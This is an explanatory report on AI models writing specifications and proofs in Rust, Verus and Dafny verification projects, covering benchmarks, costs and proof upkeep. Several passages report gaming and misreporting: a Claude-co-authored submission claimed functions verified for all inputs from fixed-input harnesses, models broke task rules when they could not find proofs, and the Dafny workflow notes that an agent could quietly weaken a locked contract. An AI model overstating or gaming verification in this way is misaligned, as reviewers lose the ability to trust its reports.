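The contest's handbook uses a function that reverses such a list to show how a proof works. The function takes nodes one at a time from the front of the original list and puts them at the front of a new one. Its loop invariant is that the two lists occupy separate memory and

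reverse(original) = reverse(remaining) + done

For the list [1, 2, 3], the remaining list after one pass is [2, 3] and the finished part is [1]. The right side is then [3, 2] + [1], which is the original list reversed. When no nodes remain, the finished part is the whole answer. To prove that each pass preserves the invariant, the programmer calls a lemma about regrouping joined lists.

The real proof covers 19 functions directly and implies that 5 others are safe. Some of its contracts also describe results. For example, the contract for adding a node at the front guarantees that the new list is that node followed by the old list, and that the recorded length increases by one. These guarantees hold for lists of any length and element type.

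VeriFast required small changes to the code, such as rewriting some loops. A second tool therefore proves that every behavior of the original code is also possible in the changed version, and a separate check compares the original with the current library. The proof still has gaps, because it assumes the standard memory allocator and VeriFast does not fully check the aliasing rules for mutable references.

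### What blocks the remaining functions

Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, and 9,635 of them (56%) were generic, meaning they work with many types. The Rust compiler makes a separate copy of a generic function for each type a program uses it with. Kani analyses those copies, so it can check a function for numbers or characters but not for every type a programmer might define. VeriFast can prove the generic version once, but needs a more detailed specification. Another 3,826 of the skipped functions take arguments, often pointers or references, for which Kani cannot yet generate all possible values.

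Compiler intrinsics are another obstacle because the compiler supplies these operations directly, leaving no Rust code for a verifier to examine. Somebody has to write a model of what each one does, and an error in the model could make a proof worthless. Cook and colleagues found 71 unsupported intrinsics and 813 other functions without models, most of which are for instructions that process several values at once. For one challenge, contestants wrote models of 565 such instructions and compared them with the real ones on random inputs. This testing found two bugs but does not prove that the models are correct.

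Some safety conditions are difficult to write as contracts. For example, one function rebuilds a shared pointer from a raw address and is safe only if another specific function produced that address. A contract that describes only the address cannot express where it came from. In other cases, undefined behaviour occurs as soon as a function creates an invalid reference, before Kani can check any postcondition.

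Concurrency is the least developed area. By March 2026, no solution had been accepted for atomic types, which threads use to share values safely, or for `Arc`, a pointer that counts how many owners its data has across threads. Much of the difficulty comes from relaxed memory, which lets threads see changes in different orders.

Suppose two atomic variables, `data` and `ready`, both start at 0. One thread sets `data` to 42 and then `ready` to 1. With relaxed memory ordering, a second thread can read 1 from `ready` and then 0 from `data`. A proof that assumes every thread sees the program's steps in one shared order would miss this possibility. For `Arc`, a mistake about ordering could let one thread release memory before another has finished using it.

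VeriFast's test suite contains a proof of a simplified `Arc` that uses the strictest memory ordering, but the standard library's `Arc` uses weaker orderings. Verus also supports proofs about concurrent code, but applying such tools to these parts of the library remains future work.

The library also keeps changing. The contest uses a copy of the code that the organisers update periodically, and all the proofs are run on every proposed change. A tool can lose its approval if its developers don't adapt it to a new version in time. Cook and colleagues want the official library to include the contracts and proofs so that maintaining them becomes part of ordinary development. The Rust language team has accepted contracts as an experimental feature, but the Rust Project notes that nearly every verification tool has its own contract language, which makes tools hard to combine.

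### Language models in the contest

There is little public evidence that language models have solved any of the challenges. Cook and colleagues tried using a language model to turn English safety comments into contracts. They describe the work as preliminary. Humans reviewed every contract, but the team did not systematically measure how many were correct or how many conditions the model missed.

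Two proposed solutions credit Claude, but neither had been accepted by spring 2026. In March, a contributor submitted 15 harnesses for the string challenge and listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author (Samuelsills (2026), in *Challenge 10*). All passed Kani, but an automated reviewer pointed out that they used fixed inputs such as "hello", so Kani followed only one path through each function. The submission listed nine functions as verified for strings of any length, although a harness with one fixed string proves nothing about other strings.

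*Verify safety of iterator adapter functions (Challenge 16)* (kasimte, 2026) is a stronger submission, with 74 harnesses for 27 functions that process sequences. Claude Opus 4.7 is a co-author of a revision from May, but its part in the original proofs is unclear. The harnesses use four specific types instead of a generic proof. The contributor argues that these are enough because safety depends on a type's size and layout, but lets the committee decide whether this meets the criteria. One function is still checked only up to length 8 because the longer check timed out.

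The automated reviewer found a precondition in this submission that could itself overflow. It also found comments describing detailed loop invariants beside annotations that contained only `true`. The revision fixed the precondition and included an explanation that `true` was there only to turn on Kani's loop mode.

Researchers have begun to use the contest's material for more systematic tests. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Kani contracts. Its benchmark includes 54 unsafe functions from the contest, with expert-written contracts as reference answers, and 70 from popular Rust libraries. *HarnessLLM* (2026) uses language models to generate the harnesses.

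More detailed evidence comes from Hifitime, a Rust library for precise timekeeping that is not part of the contest. Delmas and colleagues used an AI coding assistant to draft contracts for it, while a researcher chose the functions and reviewed the results. One contract revealed that a function subtracted where it should have added for some negative durations, and the wrong answer was the expected value in an existing test.

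The paper argues that AI-written contracts do not have to be taken on trust because Kani checks each one against the code. Its examples give limited support for this. Three of the assistant's contracts failed, two because the check took too long and one because it did not compile, so none of these failures shows Kani catching a false claim about the code. Kani also cannot detect when a contract is true but too weak to be useful, a risk the paper acknowledges elsewhere.

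No accepted solution has used Verus. It was one of four tools under review in March 2026, and the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) still listed it as under review shortly before RustConf in September. The Verus developers separately check a copy of the standard library, but only the parts they have added specifications to. Verus is better suited to new code because it provides types for writing unsafe operations and their proofs together.

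RustConf (2026) announced a talk reporting that the contest had verified more than 11,000 functions. This number is not comparable with language models' scores on Verus tasks, because Autoharness could cover most of the functions without individual specifications or proof annotations, whereas VeruSAGE-Bench tasks require a proof of a detailed contract. The contracts and invariants still missing from the standard library would be a better test of language models, but nobody appears to have published a success rate for models on the open challenges.

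## Writing the specifications

Nearly all the high scores on systems code come from tasks where people had already written the specifications. Claude Opus 4.5's 94% on VeruSAGE-Bench, GPT-5.5's completed Vero repositories and Aria's 4,257 Iris lemmas all measure how well a model proves statements it has been given. Benchmarks supply the specification partly because a verifier can check a proof but not whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

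The developer of a new system starts with only a goal, which for the verified storage project might be that a crash never corrupts a record. Before anyone can prove this, someone has to define what recovery should produce, decide which states a crash may leave behind, and write a contract for every function based on those decisions. The checksum function, for instance, needs a contract that lets the recovery code recognise a damaged record, although checksums are not part of the stated goal. The long specifications in VeruSAGE-Bench contain many such decisions.

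### Four kinds of faulty specification

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of dates with the newest first. Its specification could be wrong in four ways:

| Fault | Example | What the verifier can expose |
|---|---|---|
| False: the code does not satisfy it | The first date in the list always stays first. | It rejects the proof. A counterexample confirms the fault. |
| Unsatisfiable: no code could satisfy it | The result has exactly the same dates as the input, plus one more. | It rejects every implementation. A proof that none can exist confirms the fault. |
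| Too weak to be useful | The result is in order, newest first. (An empty list always passes.) | Nothing, until a caller or a test needs more. |
| Provable, but not what the user meant | The result has the same dates as the input, oldest first. | Nothing, if the code also sorts oldest first. |

An unsatisfiable precondition is harder to notice than an unsatisfiable postcondition. If a function requires n to be both positive and negative, no input meets the precondition, so the verifier accepts any code in the function body. The mistake shows up only when a verified caller cannot meet the precondition, so it can go unnoticed in a system's outermost functions, which have no verified callers.

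Verus can check for the most extreme specification faults by trying to prove that a precondition is always false or that a postcondition is always true. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on 7,081 model-written programs that Verus had accepted, and found such faults in only 104 (1.5%). The check misses most weak contracts because they do guarantee something.

### Five corrected lemmas in Atmosphere

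Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected five lemma statements while completing the Atmosphere file that had ten unproved lemmas. Completing the file cost $11. Yang and colleagues report that human experts confirmed all five corrections.

One of these lemmas was about removing the first element of a sequence. Write rest(s) for the sequence s without its first element. The original lemma was:

|s| > 0 → s[0] ∉ rest(s)

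The claim that removing the first element of a non-empty sequence also removes that element's value from the sequence is false. Removing the first 1 from [1, 1] leaves [1], which still contains 1.

Sonnet 4.5 did not notice this at first. After Verus had rejected several proofs, the model began to doubt the statement, found the counterexample, and looked up the library's definition of the removal operation to make sure. It then added a condition:

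|s| > 0 ∧ no_duplicates(s) → s[0] ∉ rest(s)

The new lemma is true. If s[0] also occurred in the rest of s, the same value would be at two positions, which the condition rules out.

Another true lemma, which needs no extra condition, is that removing the first element leaves one fewer copy of its value. The right repair depends on what the lemma's callers need and whether they can prove that their sequences have no duplicates, so the counterexample alone does not determine it.

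Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in the verified storage project, whose developers accepted a specification change that a model had suggested. These are useful corrections to code that experts wrote. But in the Atmosphere example, Sonnet 4.5 flagged the lemma's statement only because its proofs kept failing. If the lemma had been true but too weak, the model could have proved it and continued without flagging it.

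### Vero's audit mechanism

Faulty specifications are also a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that fails to prove a false statement looks the same as one that lacks skill. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a formal proof that a Vero task is itself faulty. Write S(p) for "program p satisfies specification S". The audit accepts proofs of three kinds:

- The supplied reference code violates at least one specification: ¬(S₁(ref) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(ref)).
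- No program can satisfy a particular specification: ¬∃p: S(p).
- Programs can satisfy each of several specifications separately, but no program can satisfy all of them together.

The team used the audit while building the benchmark and reviewed every finding by hand. The audit exposed faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, and the team repaired all 38 of them before the scored runs. Of these, 18 came from mistranslated definitions, 17 lacked a necessary condition, two did not match the reference code, and one contradicted another specification.

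The contradiction was in Verdict, the certificate checker, and concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required a decoding function to recognise "=" as padding. Another required the function to reject every character between "9" and "A" in ASCII. That range includes "=", so no function could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed the contradiction, but GPT-5.5 proved it in essentially one line.

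Three specifications in IronKV allowed any method of comparing keys. One of them was that a strictly ordered list has no duplicates. GPT-5.5 refuted it with a comparison that gives the same answer for every pair of keys. If that answer is always "smaller", for example, [1, 1] counts as strictly ordered. The team then required comparisons to obey basic laws.

A repaired specification can also be wrong. Four specifications in a bitmask library failed for bitmasks so long that the count of their 1-bits does not fit in a 64-bit number. The team's first repair was still false for lengths beyond 2⁶⁴, and a second agent rejected it. The team also proved that the reference code satisfies the final specifications, which is stronger evidence than not finding a new counterexample.

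Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. A standard estimate from two overlapping searches is 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40 faults in total, so the agents would have missed only one or two. This total is probably too low, because the estimate assumes that a fault one agent misses is no harder than average for the other to find. It also covers only faults that a formal proof can expose. Weak or unintended specifications can pass the audit, and Vero still relies on human review to catch them.

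### Writing contracts from a problem statement

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write specifications. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The model receives each problem in English, along with the input and output data types. It has to write a precondition describing the valid inputs and a postcondition describing the correct outputs, but no program or proof.

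The researchers test each specification on concrete cases, so they don't need an expert to write a reference version. They illustrate the four kinds of test with a small example, a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted array, counting from 0, or -1 if the number is absent.

| Test case | A faithful specification must | Faulty specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
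| The input array is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | accept it | The precondition requires every element to be larger than the last |
| The input array is [3, 2, 3] | reject it | The precondition checks only the array's length |
| In the first array, the answer for 24 is -1 | accept it | The postcondition does not allow for a missing number |
| In the first array, the answer for 20 is 3 | reject it | The postcondition requires only that position 3 contains 20 |

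Each problem has 234 tests on average. Many are Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break solutions that had already passed the official tests. For each test, the evaluator first tries to prove with Verus either that the specification accepts the case or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. A specification passes only if it gives the right result on every test.

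Each model had one run per problem, limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes. It could run Verus and see three sample tests, all cases that the specification should accept.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed all tests that call for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
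| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.3 Codex lost 19 points on the tests that call for rejection, so many of its specifications were too permissive. The three lowest-scoring models, all open-weight, often wrote specifications that did not compile. Opus 4.6 passed only 66% to 71% of the tests in each of the four groups, which suggests that some of its runs produced nothing usable, perhaps because of the spending limit.

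Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring types of failure:

- Some specifications omitted a property of the input that the problem guarantees. A later proof might need that property.
- Some accepted wrong outputs, such as a pair of numbers with a common factor where the problem required a pair without one.
- Some rejected correct outputs. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated condition about overlapping intervals that excluded valid answers, while Opus 4.6 found a simpler one that worked.

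The models often understood a problem well enough to solve it even when their specifications were faulty. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 (82%) of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly and that have only one correct output for each input. It also reviewed its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones that compiled.

These scores are for models from early 2026 on a small budget, so current models would probably do better. However, a finite set of tests can miss errors, and the requirements of a competition problem are stated far more completely than the goal of a new system.

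### Tests as a check on contracts

Ordinary test cases can expose weak contracts in Dafny as well. One program in the January 2026 study by Faria and colleagues, where Dafny checked every test against the contract alone, searches an array for `x` and returns an index, or -1 if `x` is absent. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 wrote these postconditions:

```
ensures index == -1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
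ensures index >= 0 ==> 0 <= index < a.Length && a[index] == x
```

Dafny accepted the method body, but every test failed. For the array [3, 2, 1, 3], a search for 2 should return 1. The contract also allows -2, because neither postcondition applies to that value. The missing line is:

`ensures -1 <= index < a.Length`

In another attempt, the model added a fourth postcondition, that the result is always the first occurrence. The code behaves this way, so Dafny accepted the contract and all the tests passed. But the English description allows any occurrence, and a later version that searches from the other end would fail the stronger contract. To catch this, the researchers added negative tests, which are assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. A search for 3 may return either index 0 or index 3, so Dafny should not be able to prove that it returns 0.

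Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Opus 4.5. In seven, Dafny had accepted the method body, and only the tests showed that the contract was too weak. Negative tests caught the four final contracts that differed from the experts' versions, and the model then corrected all four.

Wang and colleagues had older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, write the contracts and proofs for a larger set of short Verus programs. Tests exposed problems in 23.6% of the programs that Verus had accepted. Verus could prove the contract equivalent to the reference for only 63.2% of the programs that passed every test. The remaining 36.8% is not an error rate, because an equivalence proof can fail even when the contract is correct.

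To measure what the tests miss, the team made 943 small changes to correct contracts. The tests detected 82% of the changes, including 334 of the 415 that weakened a postcondition. They detected none of the 72 that strengthened one, because the code still satisfied the stronger contract. The negative tests in the Dafny study are designed to detect this kind of fault.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 reference contracts that looked suspicious and judged 36 to be probably defective. They repaired one by restoring a missing guarantee. Of the 11 model-written contracts that had failed comparison with it, 10 were equivalent to the repaired version.

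### From correcting specifications to designing them

Models can find mistakes in specifications and write good contracts for short programs. Researchers disagree about how strongly this suggests that models can also design the specifications of a whole system. Yang and colleagues write that they have "no evidence" that models are good at such design, but they did not test it.

The main reason for doubt is that correcting a specification starts with much of the work already done. In Atmosphere, people had already decided that a lemma about removing elements was worth having, and a failed proof drew attention to the mistake. A designer has to decide which facts each function should guarantee before there is any proof to fail. The chance of error also grows with the number of functions. If a model wrote each contract correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all the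 contracts right in a 20-function system less than 1% of the time.

That calculation doesn't account for feedback from the verifier. Once people have fixed the top-level specification, verification fails in a function if its internal contract is false, and in a caller if the contract is too weak for the caller's proof. An agent could therefore revise the internal contracts until the whole program verifies, without getting each one right at the first attempt. It would still have to work out which contract to change, as in the `FindMax` example, and choose abstractions that keep the proofs manageable. People still have to read the top-level specification, because the verifier doesn't check it in this way.

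The closest attempt at a whole system is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in Rocq (formerly Coq). xv6 was not designed for verification. The top-level theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the command may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

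The agents wrote the proofs and helped write the intermediate specifications, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the overall approach in detail and were "heavily involved" in designing the layers, abstractions and specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The project is good evidence that agents can help specify a real system under expert direction, but it does not show that they could have designed the specifications alone.

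The theorem also shows why people need to read a top-level specification carefully. It limits what the system may print but does not require any output, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. The two researchers point out that xv6 does produce output when run in an emulator.

Other recent projects also start from more than an informal goal:

- *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (2025) describes a file system whose code a language model generates. Developers specify what each module relies on and what it guarantees.
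- *SpecSyn* (2026) starts from existing C code and assertions about what it should achieve. It divides the program into pieces and generates specifications for each.
- *VERDICT* (2026), which is unrelated to the certificate checker, criticises methods that work upwards from the lowest-level functions. Such a method could settle the contract of `FindMax` before considering what `BestPlayer` needs. Its agents instead work in parallel from assumptions about each other's functions and then reconcile the contracts in both directions.
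- *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) infers contracts from existing code, at the scale of millions of lines, and tests them with automatically generated inputs. If the code has a bug, a contract inferred this way may describe the bug as intended behaviour.
- The Dafny workflow of Wesselink and colleagues does begin with informal descriptions, but they are descriptions of published algorithms, which are already much more precise than a goal for a new system.

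No one appears to have published a case of agents turning an informal goal into a verified system without people designing the specifications. Researchers could still help settle the dispute with a more limited experiment, in which they keep IronKV's code and its 34-line top-level specification, remove every internal contract and invariant, and measure whether an agent can supply them.

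## Cost, review and upkeep of proofs

Developers have to maintain a proof after the verifier accepts it. They rerun their proofs after every edit, so checking must be quick. They also need to understand a proof well enough to change it, and to repair it when the code, the solver or the verifier changes. Most benchmarks stop at the first successful check, so there is much less evidence about this later work.

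Checking proofs usually takes less work than reviewing or repairing them. The Verus version of IronKV's per-machine code takes 41 seconds to check on one core, while checking all of the older IronFleet project took more than six hours.

### KVerus in the Asterinas kernel

The best-documented case of a language model writing proofs for a working Verus project is CortenMM, the memory manager of the Asterinas kernel. *KVerus* reports proofs for 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM. The proofs total 1,387 lines, including six new lemmas, or 21.0% of CortenMM's proof code. Engineers reviewed them, and the Asterinas developers accepted them into the project.

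Twelve of the 23 functions concern the locking protocol and its invariants, and they account for 1,019 of the lines. Nine are about the tree that represents the page table. Only two are executable code. One of these returns the size of a memory page at a given level of the tree. With 4,096-byte pages and 8-byte table entries, its specification is

size(level) = 2^(12 + 9 × (level - 1))

but the code computes this by shifting bits, which is faster. The proof has to show that the shift never overflows and that it gives the same number as the power of two.

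Engineers sometimes rewrote proofs that Verus had already accepted. In one case, KVerus wrote more than 100 lines in seven separate blocks to prove that a starting state satisfies seven invariants. An expert later proved the same facts in 34 lines and two blocks, because they could tell which intermediate assertions Verus did not need.

The 21.0% is a share of lines, so it also rises when a proof is longer than necessary. The paper does not report how much time the engineers saved or how long they spent on review. The deployment is good evidence that a project's developers will accept model-written proofs after reviewing them, but weaker evidence of how much work they save.

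### Why models write longer proofs

Yang and colleagues measured proof length on the 688 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved. The model added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 in the human proofs. The averages were 44.2 and 17.3.

The model adds unnecessary assertions because it cannot predict which steps Verus can prove without help. In one example from Atmosphere, the claim is that if the first element of a non-empty sequence is not v, then v occurs in the sequence exactly when it occurs in the rest of it. Sonnet 4.5 called a library lemma that was enough for Verus to prove this, then added 16 unnecessary lines proving it in detail, including a proof by contradiction.

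It is just as easy to leave out an assertion that the proof needs. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) gives an example in which Dafny cannot compare the sizes of a set B and its subset A until the programmer asserts that |A - B| = 0, meaning that no element of A is outside B. A person would rarely think to write this assertion. When a missing line makes the proof fail and an extra line does little harm, it is reasonable for a model to include lines that may be unnecessary and use the verifier to check which ones are needed.

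Software can remove many of the extra proof lines afterwards by deleting them one at a time and rerunning the verifier after each deletion. This should make proofs easier to read, but it may not make them faster to check. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found in tests on Verus that using fewer assertions does not necessarily reduce verification time.

Reviewers also need to know that the agent followed the task's rules. An automatic checker made violations rare in VeruSAGE-Bench, but Yang and colleagues found that the remaining violations tended to occur when the model could not find a proof, so the hardest functions need the closest review.

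### New versions of Verus

Verus is still changing quickly. The CortenMM developers had to update their verification code eight times in six months to keep up. More than 400 lines of the VerusBench benchmark also needed changes to work with a newer release.

Newer releases of Verus, for example, require a `decreases` clause in places where older ones did not, so a model that imitates old examples will leave it out. The clause names a quantity that gets smaller on each pass through a loop, which shows that the loop ends. For the search loop shown earlier, this would be the array's length minus `r`.

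*KVerus* compares its own system with AutoVerus under three releases from 2025, using the same 313 short programs and Claude Sonnet 4 for both:

| Verus release | Proved by KVerus | Proved by AutoVerus |
|---|---|---|
| March | 254 | 234 |
| June | 217 | 187 |
| August | 251 | 178 |

From March to August, AutoVerus lost 23.9% of its successes and KVerus lost 1.2%. The paper attributes KVerus's smaller loss to its index of the current Verus documentation, which its developers can supplement with recent changes not yet documented. AutoVerus relies on fixed examples in its prompts.

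By June, KVerus was down 15%, so its index did not protect it from every update. AutoVerus had lost 47 of its 56 proofs by then, before the August release introduced the stricter rule about `decreases`, so that rule can explain only a small part of the net loss.

AutoVerus did much worse on VerusBench in this comparison than in its own paper, mostly because Verus had changed. AutoVerus proved 129 of the 150 programs under the March release, close to the original result, but only 87 under the August release.

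This experiment measures how well each system writes new proofs for a given release, but not how many finished proofs an update breaks. Breakage matters more to a project that already has thousands of lines of proof. *KVerus* recommends that projects pin the version of Verus they use, keep logs for each version, and rerun every proof after an update.

### Why an unrelated edit can break a proof

A proof can also stop passing when neither the function nor Verus has changed, a problem researchers call instability. The solver has to search for the facts it needs, and a small change elsewhere can alter that search.

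Suppose the solver has this fact, with f(x) as its trigger:

∀x: f(x) < f(g(x))

If f(3) appears during the search, the solver applies the fact to 3 and gets f(3) < f(g(3)). The new expression f(g(3)) also matches the trigger, so the solver can apply the fact again to get f(g(3)) < f(g(g(3))), and so on without end. The proof may need only the first of these steps and one other fact. If the solver reaches the other fact early, it finishes at once, but otherwise it may run out of time.

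An edit that has no effect on the logic can change this order. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) notes that even renaming something can make verification impractical. The edit can be far from the proof, because each query includes many facts from elsewhere. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. The query for one step of its loop invariant is about 6,000 lines long, mostly because Verus includes general facts about vectors and other standard types.

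Evans and colleagues measured instability by shuffling the order of the statements in a query, which cannot change its meaning. They called a query unstable if the solving times varied by at least as much as their average:

standard deviation / mean ≥ 1

For queries where some of the shuffled versions timed out, the measure was the share of versions that the solver finished. With Z3, 8% of randomly chosen queries from model checkers and 29% of the hard ones were unstable. For queries from symbolic execution tools, the figure was 1% or less. None of the queries came from Verus or Dafny, so these rates may not apply to them, but both also use Z3.

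Even a low rate causes trouble in a large project. If an update gave each of 1,000 queries a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fail is

1 - 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Changing the solver is even riskier. Shah and colleagues collected 21,531 queries from projects in Verus, Dafny and a similar language called F*. Z3 solves nearly all of them, but only because the developers kept working on each proof until Z3 accepted it. Another leading solver, cvc5, solved 95.3% of 4,086 of the Verus queries within a minute. A project that switched to cvc5 might have to rework the proofs behind about one query in twenty, even though every statement in them is still true.

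Programmers often get little help repairing a failed proof. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that a timeout may give no hint about which part of the proof needs more detail. It addresses this by splitting the proof into parts and working on each separately.

### A Dafny workflow that measures the solver

Wesselink and colleagues designed their Dafny workflow partly to address this problem. They used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in a coding agent to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly about graphs. The results contain about 74,500 lines and more than 2,300 lemmas, and checking them all takes about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

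The workflow has ten steps:

1. The agent rewrites the published algorithm as pseudocode and lists anything ambiguous.
2. It writes the contract. A person reviews the contract and pseudocode, and the workflow then locks them.
3. Software generates Dafny and Python versions of the program.
4. The agent tests the Python version on random inputs.
5. It writes loop invariants and arguments that each loop ends.
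6. It tests the invariants in Python and plans the lemmas.
7. It writes a full draft of the proof without running Dafny.
8. It gets each proof obligation to pass separately.
9. It gets the whole file to pass within the resource limits and checks for unproved assumptions.
10. It saves the results and a record of the work for later projects.

The lock in step 2 also covers every definition the contract depends on. Otherwise, an agent could weaken the contract by changing one of those definitions without touching the contract's text.

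The tests in step 6 can find an invariant that is true but too weak. The software slightly changes a state from a real run and, if the changed state still satisfies the invariants, runs the next piece of code from there. If an invariant is then false, the agent has a concrete counterexample, which Verus and Dafny often don't provide. The team also used these tests on seven proofs that had kept failing despite every attempt to help the solver, and in all seven the statement was false.

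Steps 8 and 9 are separate because Dafny normally sends several obligations to the solver together, and the extra facts can cause a timeout even when each obligation passes alone. The most effective remedy was to hide the definitions used in a method's contract and invariants and supply each fact the method needs through a lemma.

In the proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a graph that every route to a given point must pass through, 36 obligations still timed out when the agent had hidden only some of the definitions. After it hid all of them, none timed out, and the solver's work fell from 2,098 million to 144 million resource units, a measure of the steps it performs. Hiding only some definitions often failed in other proofs too.

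Checking each assertion separately also helped in many cases. It cut the solver's work on one method from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million. But it made the solver run out of memory on another, so the agent had to measure the effect for each method.

Nineteen of the 37 algorithms passed within a day of the team saving the pseudocode. Others took up to 123 calendar days, including long periods when work had stalled. Progress on several of the slow ones resumed after the team added tools for measuring the solver.

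People did less as the workflow improved. At first, they suggested proof techniques and changed the strategy when the agent was stuck. Later they mostly reviewed contracts, watched progress and stepped in occasionally. For one difficult graph algorithm, a person only chose the problem and monitored the work, though the agent could draw on a detailed published proof from another system. The team's one unfinished algorithm has reached 16,658 lines. The agent was stuck in a loop on it until a discussion with a person led to the idea of mapping the dependencies between facts and proving them from the bottom up.

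These results show that an agent can do most of the detailed solver work on a large Dafny proof. However, the algorithms tested are well known, and the models have probably seen them in training. The team did not compare the workflow with human-led verification or test how later changes affect the finished proofs. They list readability and maintainability as future work.

### Proofs after the code changes

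No benchmark appears to test whether models can repair Verus or Dafny proofs after someone edits the code. *VerusWeave* uses the term "proof repair" for a different task, in which the agent fills in missing proof while the code and specification stay fixed.

The closest test is in Lean. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 new versions of 185 short programs, each behaving exactly like its original. They then reran the old proofs unchanged on the new versions. People had written some of these proofs, and three small models trained to write proofs had written the others.

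Every proof still passed when the edit only gave the program's result a temporary name. When the edit moved all or part of a function's body into a new helper function, only 4.3% of the human proofs passed, along with 13.3% to 26.8% of the models' proofs. Nearly all the human proofs begin by expanding the function's definition, and after this edit that step reveals only a call to the helper.

Most of these failures were easy to fix. Editing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 human proofs to which Mandiga and Li could apply such a fix, and 58 of 85 model proofs. Proofs that often fail after an edit can therefore still be easy to repair. The human proofs are also a weak standard for comparison, because people wrote them to check the benchmark and had no reason to make them last.

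Moving executable code into a helper function could require more work in Verus or Dafny, because someone has to write a contract for the helper that is strong enough for the old proof to still work.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a larger repair in a real project. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. Its original proof did not cover data that can change after its creation. Such changes can make an older object point to a newer one, which breaks the collector's invariant. OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proofs under human supervision. The project uses a verifier for C programs, not Verus or Dafny. A success rate also can't be estimated from one supervised case.

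Researchers could build a better test from the history of a verified project. They could find past edits that changed both code and proof, give an agent the new code with the old proof, and compare the cost with that of writing the proof from scratch. The old proof would probably be a valuable starting point, as the developers' partial proofs were for Sonnet 4.5 in Atmosphere.

### What a proof costs

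Yang and colleagues report the cost of each attempt on the normal VeruSAGE-Bench tasks. The last column gives total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of proofs.

| Model and agent | Tasks proved | Cost per task | Time per task | Cost per successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general agent | 94% | $13.65 | 15.3 min | $14.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general agent | 81% | $5.61 | 7.2 min | $6.92 |
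| Claude Sonnet 4.5, custom Verus system | 67% | $1.47 | 6.9 min | $2.19 |
| GPT-5, custom Verus system | 56% | $0.52 | 12.7 min | $0.93 |

Costs varied widely around the averages. Opus 4.5 cost $1.86 per task on Anvil's temporal-logic library and $32.87 per task on the Anvil controllers, where one failed attempt cost more than $500.

The last few proofs cost the most. With the same agent, Opus 4.5 proved 109 more tasks than Sonnet 4.5 for about $6,800 more, or about $63 per additional proof. A project could save money by trying a cheap model first and using the expensive one only when that fails. The saving would be smaller than the success rates suggest, because the remaining tasks are likely to cost more than average.

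It may also be better for the second model to start from scratch, since a weaker model's partial proofs, unlike those from the Atmosphere developers, can evidently do more harm than good. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the partial proofs that o4-mini had written for two functions. Finishing one proof cost $13.70, compared with $0.81 from scratch, and finishing the other cost $18.20, compared with $14.70.

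### Training a smaller model

Another way to lower the cost is to train a small model for this job. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, from February 2026, describes a method called VeruSyn. Too little human-written Verus code exists to train a model, so VeruSyn generated 6.9 million verified programs as training data.

The team generated Verus programs with proofs in two ways. First, they gave a model already trained on Verus examples only the opening of its usual prompt, with no program, and it generated both a program and a proof. Second, Verus experts wrote short examples of each feature in the official tutorial, and the model produced thousands of variations on each. The team kept the programs that Verus accepted and removed near-duplicates. They also added 4,557 records of Sonnet 4.5 working on proofs step by step, including its mistakes and corrections.

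The team used this material to train an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. With up to 600 samples per task, the model proved 49% of 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks for $0.61 each. Sonnet 4.5 proved 54% under the same procedure, for $39.24 each.

On this benchmark, the small set of work records helped more than the millions of generated programs. A model trained only on the records proved 41%, compared with 20% for one trained only on the programs. On the short programs in VerusBench, the model trained on generated programs did better, proving 84% compared with 58%. Most of the generated programs were also short, so they prepared the model better for VerusBench.

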